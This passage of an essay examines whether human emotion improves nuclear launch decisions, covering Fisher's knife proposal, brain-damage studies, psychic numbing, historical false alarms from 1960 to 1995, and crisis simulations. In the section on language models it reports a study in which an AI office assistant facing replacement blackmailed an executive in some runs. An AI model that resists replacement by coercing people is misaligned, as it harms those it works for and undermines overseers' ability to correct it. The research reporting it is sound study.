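In the March 1981 issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher made the best-known proposal for bringing emotion into the decision. The historian Wellerstein (2012) quotes it at length in *The Heart of Deterrence*. Fisher suggested moving the launch code from the case that an officer carries near the president to a capsule implanted next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would carry a butcher knife, and a president who wanted to fire nuclear weapons would first have to kill him with it. Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were appalled. They said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement and that he "might never push the button."

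The president would learn nothing new from using the knife, since he already knows that tens of millions of people would die. Fisher thought that the jargon of war plans let a president approve those deaths without taking in what he was approving. His friends thought that the horror of killing someone would distort the president's judgement. Both could be partly right. A president who could order millions of deaths but could not bring himself to kill one person has probably not grasped what he is ordering. But much of the horror would come from the physical act of stabbing, and that kind of horror does not show that a decision is wrong, since it would also stop most people from performing surgery.

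The proposal would also obstruct every launch equally, whether the attack that prompted it was real or imaginary. People who think all nuclear use is wrong will see this as an advantage, but supporters of deterrence will worry that an enemy who knew about the knife would have less reason to fear retaliation.

Fisher's proposal depends on a human making the decision. If a computer had to stop the volunteer's heart before releasing the codes, the requirement would add a step but give the computer no reason to reconsider.

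According to Wellerstein, the physicist Owen Chamberlain suggested in the mid-1980s that the 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower send a relative, perhaps a grandchild, to live in the other. This would give leaders a larger personal stake in avoiding nuclear war, though Chamberlain admitted it was a gimmick. Wellerstein sees it as an answer to moral hazard (taking risks whose consequences fall on others), since leaders may have a bunker and most citizens do not. The exchange would work even on leaders who felt little for strangers, but it is hard to see what could give a machine a similar stake.

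### Recognising an adversary's fear

States often frighten each other by accident. When one state strengthens its defences, its neighbour may mistake this for preparation for an attack and arm in response, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. In *The Security Dilemma* (2008), Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler use the term "security dilemma sensibility" for the ability and willingness to see that an adversary may be acting out of fear, and that one's own actions may have caused that fear.

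Suppose Russian missile submarines suddenly leave port. They may be preparing to fire, or Russian leaders may expect an American strike and want to protect the submarines from it. An American president who considers only the first explanation may put US forces on alert, which would give Russian leaders more reason to fear a strike.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Llewellyn Thompson correctly judged what the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept. Thompson had come to know Khrushchev while serving as ambassador in Moscow. On 27 October 1962 he told President Kennedy that Khrushchev might withdraw his missiles if he could say that he had saved Cuba from an invasion. Kennedy doubted it, but he offered a promise not to invade, and this became part of the settlement.

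Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler apply the idea to AI in a paper whose title calls AI "a complement, not a substitute" in nuclear crisis decisions. According to Scimex's summary, *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they argue that AI can offer an unemotional perspective and help leaders untangle an opponent's several motives. But they also argue that it cannot experience fear or trust, and that people should keep oversight of it.

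Their division of labour is sensible, but it needs a reason why recognising fear should require being able to feel it. A program could list the defensive explanation for the submarines next to the aggressive one, and a frightened president might need that reminder. Feeling fear could still contribute in two ways. Someone who has been afraid may find the defensive explanation easier to believe. Fear can also be a basis for trust, since if Khrushchev badly wanted a way out, he had some reason to think Kennedy did too. He could not have reasoned this way about a machine that had nothing to be afraid of.

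### Moral choices after brain damage

The best evidence that emotion influences moral judgement comes from people who have lost some of their capacity for emotion. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead needed to generate normal emotions. The patients had generally normal intelligence and still knew society's moral rules, but showed very little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients whose brain damage had spared the areas important for emotion.

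All participants answered questions about 50 imaginary situations. In 21 of them, the proposed action was a "personal" harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar that would otherwise hit five people. When the choice was easy, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the trouble of raising it, all six patients rejected the harmful action, as did nearly everyone else. The groups differed on 13 hard cases, such as smothering one's baby to save other people. The patients' odds of approving the harmful action were 4.7 times those of healthy participants and 5.4 times those of participants with other brain damage. The groups did not differ significantly on less emotional dilemmas, such as diverting the boxcar away from five people and towards one.

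Six patients is a small sample, but later studies found similar results. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014) lists about ten of these studies, which cover this kind of damage as well as head injuries and a form of dementia. The review *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (2012) reports that healthy people whose skin reacts more strongly to such dilemmas are less willing to endorse the harm.

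These results don't show that the patients judged badly. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best total outcome, would say that they had lost a prejudice. But *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018) reports that such patients also neglect intentions and judge mainly by outcomes, which is harder to see as an improvement. A leader who did the same might treat an accidental launch like a deliberate attack.

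The same patients can also be unusually angry. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with this damage refused unfair offers more often than other people, even though this lost them money, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled frustration. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) notes that the game also involved real money, while the dilemmas asked only what people ought to do. Either way, the patients combined less horror at harming others with more anger when provoked, a combination few people would want in a president.

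More emotion does not necessarily produce better judgement either. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The patients showed raised emotional arousal and rejected harming one person to save others more often than healthy people did.

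The language models that Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested favoured inaction more than people did, while Koenigs's patients were readier to act. The models resemble the patients in that they can state the rules and presumably feel nothing, but they learned from text written mostly by people with intact emotions and were then trained in how to answer. A lack of feeling therefore need not show up in their answers as it does in a patient's.

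### Compassion and large numbers

People's feelings are a poor guide to the scale of suffering. The American psychologist Paul Slovic, who has spent much of his career studying this failure, calls it psychic numbing. Slovic and Lin open a chapter on nuclear decisions with a passage in which the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi wrote that he was "unable to multiply one man's suffering". Szent-Györgyi said that he would risk his life for one suffering man, yet could discuss the destruction of whole cities without emotion.

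Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, tested whether compassion weakens as early as the second victim. They asked 208 Swedish students how much of 70 kronor they would give to a hungry child. The students offered 37.7 kronor on average when they saw either a girl or a boy, but 26.3 when they saw both. Another 168 students, using real money they had just earned, gave 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to two. Students also felt better about giving to one child, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in donations.

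The effect with real money was small, and it was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers could use because they had predicted its direction. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) found no difference between charity appeals about one victim and those about many. It is therefore doubtful that compassion reliably shrinks when a second child is added, but much more plausible that it fails to grow in proportion to the number of victims. When newspapers printed photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old refugee who had drowned, daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold, according to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* (2020). The drowning of 700 refugees the following year drew far less attention.

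Numbing also appears when people consider nuclear strikes. In the survey experiments reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Americans supported a strike expected to kill 2 million Iranian civilians about as much as one expected to kill 100,000, as long as no more than 1,000 American soldiers' lives were at stake.

This is a problem for the view that leaders need feeling to appreciate what a nuclear war would do. They may feel compassion for one burned child but hardly feel the difference between a strike on a military base and a strike on a capital. Software will treat 2 million deaths as twenty times 100,000, but that calculation gives no one a reason to care about the deaths. Fisher's volunteer was meant to provide that reason. He is a single, identifiable person, the kind of victim people respond to most. Films can have a similar effect. After President Reagan watched *The Day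 After*, a 1983 television film about families in Kansas and Missouri during a nuclear war, he wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed", though he must have heard casualty estimates before.

### Anger and revenge

A leader would feel more than compassion and dread after a nuclear attack. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, argue that the desire for revenge makes nuclear deterrence believable. Retaliation cannot restore a ruined country, so a purely rational leader might not retaliate. Enemies still expect retaliation, because everyone knows that badly hurt people want to hit back and expect to enjoy it. In their view, this desire evolved because it discouraged attacks. If they are right, Kavka's leader could intend to retaliate without corrupting himself, because anger would drive him to do it once he was attacked.

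They distinguish retaliation driven by anger from retaliation driven by hatred. Anger usually leads to a proportionate response, which is meant to change the other side's behaviour and leaves room for a settlement. Hatred leads to revenge, which aims at the enemy's suffering or destruction and need not be proportionate. They cite experiments on the Arab-Israeli conflict in which making people angrier increased their support for compromise, while increasing their hatred reduced it. They also report that retaliation often doesn't bring the pleasure people expect, since in some studies most people felt worse afterwards.

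The paper is theoretical and has no evidence from leaders who had to decide whether to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because no leader has faced that decision. Explanations of how emotions evolved are also hard to test. But the paper's central claim depends only on enemies expecting revenge, which is plausible.

Even so, the desire for revenge that prevents war before an attack becomes dangerous once a leader believes an attack has begun. If the warning is false, he will want to punish people who have done nothing. A vengeful leader may also dismiss evidence that a single missile was launched by accident. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi cite Fidel Castro, who they say would have launched a suicidal nuclear attack on the United States in 1962 if he had had authority over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The danger also depends on whether those around the leader can restrain him. McDermott (2026),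 in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, notes that many new nuclear powers have personalistic regimes, in which institutions do little to check a leader's psychological tendencies, including overconfidence.

Emotion therefore restrains some decisions and drives others towards escalation. An argument for keeping humans in charge because they feel emotion depends on their feeling the right emotions in the right circumstances, much as Aristotle praised people who are angry with the right person, to the right degree and at the right time. A leader would need to fear making a mistake while the evidence was uncertain, and to care about enemy civilians even after many civilians on the leader's own side had died. Governments do little to ensure this. The American armed forces screen the officers who handle nuclear weapons for emotional stability, but nobody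 screens the president in the same way.

### What language models recognise, and what they may have inside

Software has become good at recognising emotions in written tests. For *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. A typical question describes a situation and asks what the person in it probably feels, or how best to handle a colleague's distress. The models answered 81% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. GPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which were about as difficult for human participants as the originals.

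These results make it hard to maintain that AI cannot recognise emotions at all. But the tests are quite different from the problem Thompson faced in 1962. Each question describes a situation accurately and offers a short list of answers, one of which the test's designers consider correct. Thompson had to read Khrushchev, who was trying to conceal how worried he was and had sent two contradictory letters. Researchers in Australia and Switzerland developed the tests, so a high score is also weak evidence that an AI system can read leaders from very different political cultures.

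A test score cannot show whether a model feels anything, because the model could have learned from text which answers people give, so researchers have started to look inside the models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic had their company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and found a characteristic pattern for each emotion. The patterns also appeared in other settings. For example, as the dose of a painkiller that a user described taking increased, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the one for "calm" grew weaker.

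The researchers then altered the patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changed. In one test, an early version of the model worked as an office assistant and learned that an executive who was having an affair was about to replace it. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Blackmail became more common when the researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate" or weakened "nervous", and rarer when they strengthened "calm". When they made "angry" very strong, the model sometimes revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

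So the patterns influence what the model does, in ways that resemble how the corresponding emotions influence people. The researchers did not claim that the model feels these emotions. Philosophers who define an emotion by what it does may call such a pattern a simple form of fear. Others hold that fear is partly the perception of one's own racing heart and tense muscles, which a language model lacks. No experiment has yet settled which view is right. The same patterns are active when the model writes about a fictional character's fear, which also fits the simpler explanation that the model is representing an emotion without having one.

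For a nuclear decision, how an AI system behaves may matter more than whether it feels emotion. An internal pattern that made the system hesitate would have some of the same effect as dread, and one that made it act desperately would be dangerous, whether or not the system felt anything.

### Would a machine without fear or anger decide better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could eventually behave better in battle than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it need not shoot first out of fear, and it will not take revenge for a dead comrade. The argument seems to apply more strongly to a president who has just heard that his capital will be destroyed in fifteen minutes.

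If an attack has already happened and retaliation would save nobody, a system that simply minimised deaths would hold its fire, while an enraged president might not. But if a government expected to be attacked, and its planners estimated that striking first would kill 5 million people abroad and save 8 million at home, the same system would recommend the strike. A person horrified at killing 5 million people might refuse, or at least ask how sure the planners were of the 8 million. The results from Koenigs's patients suggest that this reluctance depends partly on feeling. The system is therefore safer than the president in the first case but more dangerous in the second, and its designers would have to write or train something like reluctance into it.

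The Anthropic experiments also give reason not to assume that a language model would be calm. These models learn from human writing, which is full of fear and revenge, and what they learn can affect their choices without outward signs of agitation.

If a machine only advises, its lack of emotion might still affect the person it advises. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, suggests that anyone told to launch a nuclear weapon will feel less pressure if an AI system has supported the decision, which would probably lower the threshold for launching. This is conjecture, unsupported by an experiment, but it raises a risk missing from Arkin's argument. A president who feels less responsible may also feel less need to ask further questions.

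Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes training a program on past false alarms to make the best case that the current alarm is also false. This advice would complement the president's fear, because fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake gives a person a motive for wanting such a case. Sankaran quotes Petrov as saying he did not want to be responsible for a third world war. The program would have no such motive, but it could give a frightened officer specific reasons to wait.

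## Did human judgement prevent nuclear war in past false alarms?

In past false alarms, officers had to find their own reasons to wait, usually within minutes. Declassified records indicate that people did recognise the errors, but in the American cases they did so mainly because other data contradicted the alarm, and no available record shows that any of these alarms led to a launch order. Popular histories tend to give individual judgement a larger role, describing one person whose common sense overruled a machine.

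### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising Moon and set off the highest alarm level at NORAD. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. A popular story, told in Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, is that the Canadian officer Roy Slemon called off the alert because Khrushchev was in New York. Khrushchev was in fact there for a United Nations meeting, which would have been a good reason to doubt the warning.

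Two declassified histories mention neither detail and give a less dramatic explanation. The radar's computers were supposed to work out each missile's path and predict where it would land. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, no predictions followed this alarm, so NORAD's staff treated it as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same account and adds that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, also treated the alarm as false. Neither history describes any preparation to launch.

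Ray also records that the Moon took 20 minutes to rise from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, while a missile would have completed most of its flight in that time. The evidence against the alarm therefore came from the same system that had raised it, and the staff had to notice what was missing.

The Air Force had opened the site without a tracking radar, partly because it lacked the money. The radar was meant in part to reduce false alarms. Engineers soon filtered out echoes from the Moon, but they then needed separate corrections for false reports caused by electrical interference from passing vehicles and, later, by satellites.

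### Test software and a faulty chip, 1979 and 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. This corrects the usual explanation that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

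*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes the three kinds of emergency telephone conference in American procedure. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared their data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers and began to protect the forces, for example by getting aircraft ready to leave. Only a missile attack conference included the president, and by October 1980 nobody had convened one.

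In November 1979, officers held a threat assessment conference during a false alarm. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House file, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but within a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that the warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected nothing. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

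Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but his message was secret and Carter could have checked it, so his version deserves more weight.

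A different fault appeared at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip in the communications equipment failed and randomly replaced some zeros with twos. SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. The duty controller had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, so he sent the crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC also telephoned NORAD, whose staff had seen no missiles.

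Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts recognised the error within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that made sense for an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the displays went from two missiles to none and then to 200. The lack of satellite and radar detections exposed the error in both 1979 and 1980. The odd pattern of numbers helped in 1980 but would have been little help in 1979, when the screens showed a scenario designed to look like an attack.

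The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Following the procedure for such conferences, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave. It took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while trying to find its cause, and SAC crews started their engines again. Technicians had installed a program to recognise a repeat of the error, but it did not detect this one immediately. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers contained this alarm without a threat assessment conference.

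Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, recounts one of these alarms in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. At three in the morning, a military assistant called and woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report a Soviet attack. In a second call, the assistant said there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches.

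Gates's story of a night-time warning to Brzezinski of 2,200 missiles is usually dated to November 1979, but that alarm came in the daytime. June 1980 fits the hour better, and the figure of 2,200 looks like the result of a faulty chip that turned zeros into twos. On either date, Brzezinski's own judgement was leading him towards recommending retaliation, and he changed his mind because somebody gave him the readings from other sensors.

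### Petrov's five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the reports highly reliable. Sunlight reflected from high clouds to a satellite had probably caused the false alarm.

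Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and nobody ordered him to. His job was to assess the data and report to his superiors at the warning system's headquarters. They reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false before he could be sure, and he later said he had been about 50 percent confident.

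He had two reasons for doubt besides the small number of missiles. The satellite system had been in service for only about a year and he did not trust it, and the staff who watched the satellites' visual images could not see any missiles. Ground radars would have detected a real attack only several minutes later, once the missiles had risen above the horizon.

Accounts differ on what Stanislav Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack. Bruce Blair thought that Soviet leaders with only minutes to decide might well have retaliated. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no such decision could have rested on a single source of data. The General Staff could also have noticed that five missiles was an unusually small number for a first strike, and radar would soon have shown no incoming missiles.

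However, the alarm came at a bad time. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior Soviet political, military and intelligence officials feared a Western first strike in 1983, to varying degrees. A 1990 American intelligence review, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". Petrov probably removed a real danger, but nobody knows how large it was, so the evidence doesn't establish that he saved the world.

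### How much should anyone believe an alarm?

We can express Petrov's reasoning as a calculation, using invented numbers. Suppose that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, so we can't conclude from these figures alone that an alarm is almost certainly real.

A sensor might detect 99% of attacks and give a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one. If the chance of an attack on a calm day is 1 in 100,000, a million such days would bring about 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of alarms would be real. If the daily chance rises to 1 in 100, as it might in a severe crisis, a million days would bring 9,900 real alarms and 990 false ones. About 91% of alarms would then be real, although the sensor has not changed.

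Further evidence changes these figures. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a real attack by the chance of seeing the evidence in an attack and divides them by the chance of seeing it in a false alarm. If a report of only five missiles is 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in an attack, the odds in the crisis fall from ten to one in favour of an attack to five to one against, and the chance that the alarm is real drops to about 17%.

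| | Calm day | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack before the alarm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 1% | about 91% |
| The same, if the report shows only five missiles | about 0.02% | about 17% |
| The same, if a second sensor sees nothing instead | about 0.01% | about 9% |

The last row assumes a second sensor that is just as good as the first and fails independently of it. When the second sensor detects nothing, that is stronger evidence of a false alarm than the small number of missiles, which helps to explain why the American officers in 1979 and 1980 became confident so quickly. The evidence would be much weaker if one fault could affect both sensors.

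A 17% chance of a real attack would still be terrifying. But five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, so waiting would have done it little military harm. The small number of missiles therefore gave Petrov a reason to doubt the attack and made it less dangerous to dismiss the warning wrongly.

In a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous, someone who already expects an attack has more reason to believe the alarm. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers were sceptical from the start in 1979 because tension between the superpowers was low. Soviet leaders in 1983 might have thought an attack much more likely before any alarm. If that estimate rested on a misreading of Western intentions, careful reasoning from it would still have misled them, and a computer program using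 the same estimate would have made the same mistake.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of northern Norway. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. On the radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine, and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that it looked like the opening phase of an attack. An attack could begin with a single missile that exploded at high altitude and blinded Russia's radars before others arrived, so detecting only one was less reassuring than the small number of missiles had been to Petrov.

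Russian procedure was to alert the leadership while officers tracked the object, and this alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. He later said he had activated the mobile terminal that let him communicate with his commanders and authorise a launch, though activating it was not an order to launch. Within minutes, officers could see that the rocket was moving away from Russia, and relations with the West were fairly good at the time. No individual is known to have talked the others out of a mistake. Much of what the public knows about Yeltsin's part comes from Yeltsin himself, so it is hard to say how seriously he took the warning.

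Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews.

### Arkhipov's objection, 1962

The incident that may have come closest to the use of a nuclear weapon was an encounter at sea rather than a false alarm from a warning system. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59, which was carrying a nuclear torpedo, and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. The Americans had sent Moscow a description of the signal, but Soviet submarine officers later said they had never received it. B-59 was out of contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down, and the heat inside was making men faint.

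According to Vadim Orlov, a communications specialist on board, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought that a war might already have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, happened to be travelling on B-59 and helped to calm Savitsky, who brought the submarine to the surface.

Orlov described an argument in which another officer helped Arkhipov restrain the captain. He did not describe the formal vote of the popular version, in which three officers had to agree before the torpedo could be fired and Arkhipov alone voted no. The captain of another submarine on the same mission doubted that Savitsky had given the order. In Arkhipov's account, the greatest danger came after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby, which could easily have looked like an attack.

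The rules were also unclear. The written orders required permission from Moscow, but some captains remembered an admiral telling them they could fire if an attack made a hole in the hull. In the other incidents, several layers of command separated the person who saw the alarm from the weapons. On B-59, a few exhausted men suspected they were under attack and had a nuclear weapon on board. If Savitsky gave the order, as Orlov claimed, the danger came from his judgement, and a colleague's judgement was one of the few safeguards left.

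### What could a program have done?

Much of the checking in these incidents was simple enough to automate. A program can hold back an alarm when no impact point follows, and it can compare the number of missiles on a display with what the satellites and radars report. After June 1980, NORAD added software to check that outgoing messages matched the data behind them, and it stopped using the attack format for routine test messages. It also gave its staff a screen showing what the other command posts were receiving, which they could not see before. In 1995, a program that compared each launch with a list of announced launches would have done better than the Russian offices that failed to pass on Norway's message.

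But engineers made these corrections after something had gone wrong. Nobody had planned for a fault that turned a test message into an attack warning. The officers could deal with it because they knew what an attack should look like and could see that this was different, even before they knew the cause. Shanahan's list of irreplaceable human abilities also includes contextual understanding and common sense, and this kind of case supports him. A modern program might well flag such data as strange, but it would then need a way to decide whether the cause was a broken chip or an unusual attack.

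A programmer could similarly turn Petrov's inference into a rule that treats reports of fewer than, say, ten missiles as doubtful. But someone would first have to think about why an enemy would or would not attack with so few, and the answer depends on the political situation and the enemy's weapons. A fixed rule would also be dangerous if the enemy learned of it. In 1962, a program would have had nothing to compare, and someone had to realise that the explosions around the submarine might be a message.

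As with Orlando's evidence, most of the judgement in these incidents was about facts. The strongest evidence of moral judgement is Petrov's wish not to be responsible for a world war, and perhaps Arkhipov's restraint, but neither man's motives can be separated from his reading of the evidence.

### Why the good outcomes prove less than they seem to

An all-out nuclear war started over a false alarm might have left no historians to study it, so the cases available for study are the ones that ended well, whether the people involved were reliable or lucky. This survivorship bias is only partial, because a mistaken launch could have led to a smaller war that left a record.

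The number of cases is also small. If people wrongly ordered a launch in 45% of serious alarms, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through five without a launch. This calculation treats the five alarms as equally dangerous, which they were not, but it shows that five alarms without a launch are only weak evidence that human judgement is reliable.

The incidents also don't show whether the people who judged these alarms correctly would have recognised a real attack. Every alarm was false, so an officer or a machine that dismissed all warnings without examining them would have had a perfect record. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of erroneous data. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, raised a related concern in 1979, writing that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the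 "complacency" with which officials handled them disturbed him.

People also caused many of the faults. They connected test software to a live warning system, chose a test message that looked like a warning, and mislaid the Norwegian notice. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm, but the request was refused for lack of funds. Defenders of automation can reasonably say that the people who caught these errors were correcting other people's mistakes. But fewer people would not necessarily have meant fewer errors, because people also design, buy and test automated systems.

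Brown, Hart and Goldwater all concluded that the American system had worked, because people had corrected the machines before anything irreversible happened. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, disputed this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that organisations running complicated, closely connected technology are bound to have serious accidents eventually, even when their members are competent and careful. Extra safeguards can help, but they also make a system more complicated and give it new ways to fail. The 1980 alarm fits his argument well, because the false attack arrived through the test messages that NORAD sent constantly to make the warning system more reliable. The conference that was meant to calm everyone down also led to an aircraft taking off.

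Sagan also thought that organisations learn poorly from near misses, because their leaders have reasons to blame a cheap chip or a careless technician and declare the problem solved. He described a false alarm on 28 October 1962, the day after the confrontation with B-59, when radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba. A test tape had been running when a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979, test data again caused a false alarm at NORAD.

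He also warned that luck had played a part. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, the false alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Hart and Goldwater's report shows that such a coincidence was plausible. In March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, Soviet submarines launched four missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared to follow a course unusual enough to prompt a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed that night, the satellites would have detected real launches, and the officers would have lost their best reason for disbelieving the screens.

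Independent sensors and layered procedures therefore deserve much of the credit that popular accounts give to individuals. But people still had to decide which data to believe, and procedures sometimes made the situation worse. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep the command that judged whether an attack was real separate from the command that would respond, so that their judgements would be independent. An AI system that screened warnings could add another check, but on Sagan's argument it would also be one more part that could fail, perhaps in a way no officer had seen before.

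## How do people and language models act in simulated nuclear crises?

No American president has had to decide during a false alarm whether to retaliate, so there is little historical evidence of how well a leader would judge. Researchers have tried to study this with simulations, first with people and more recently with language models. In a simulation, they can repeat the same crisis many times and change a single detail. But no lives are at stake, and the designer decides what counts as winning.

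### Playing the president

Sharon Weiner, of American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, built a virtual-reality simulation in which the player is the American president. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card of codes a president uses to prove his identity. In the simulation, early warning systems report that missiles are heading for the United States. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the player has 15 minutes to respond and can choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 million and 45 million people.

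Weiner and Kütt ran the study from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which cooperated on the project. It consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations. The program says the results call into question whether any president would decide rationally when told of an incoming strike. American procedure assumes that the president would weigh the options in the briefing. If the finding holds for real presidents, having a person in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because that person may choose without weighing the options much.

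The players were students and policy staff, not presidents, though most presidents have also had little practice at this decision. The simulation's design also reflects its makers' concerns. In Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, the project's team criticises American land-based missiles for creating "enormous pressure" to launch before an attack destroys them. The simulation puts players under that pressure, so it offers little evidence about how a leader would act with days to think. The pressure is not unrealistic, however, because Blair's timetable leaves a president about seven minutes. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) includes transcripts of the sessions and of interviews held afterwards, so other researchers can check how players reached their choices.

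The list of options may affect the decision as much as the time available. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, published on Arithmetic of Compassion, a website about Paul Slovic's field of research, reports that many people choose not to launch when the list explicitly includes that option. When it does not, most people choose some form of retaliation, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. If presidents behave similarly, whoever drafts the war plans could influence the decision by including or omitting the option not to launch.

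### Would the public object?

Many scholars think that leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945 partly because of a "nuclear taboo", a shared sense that such use is wrong regardless of its military value. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether the American public shares this taboo in "Atomic Aversion" (2013). A representative sample of Americans read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. When both were equally likely to work, only about one in five people preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and the conventional one 45%, about half preferred it.

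Most people who rejected nuclear weapons in the first case therefore did so because something else worked equally well, not because they were following an absolute rule.

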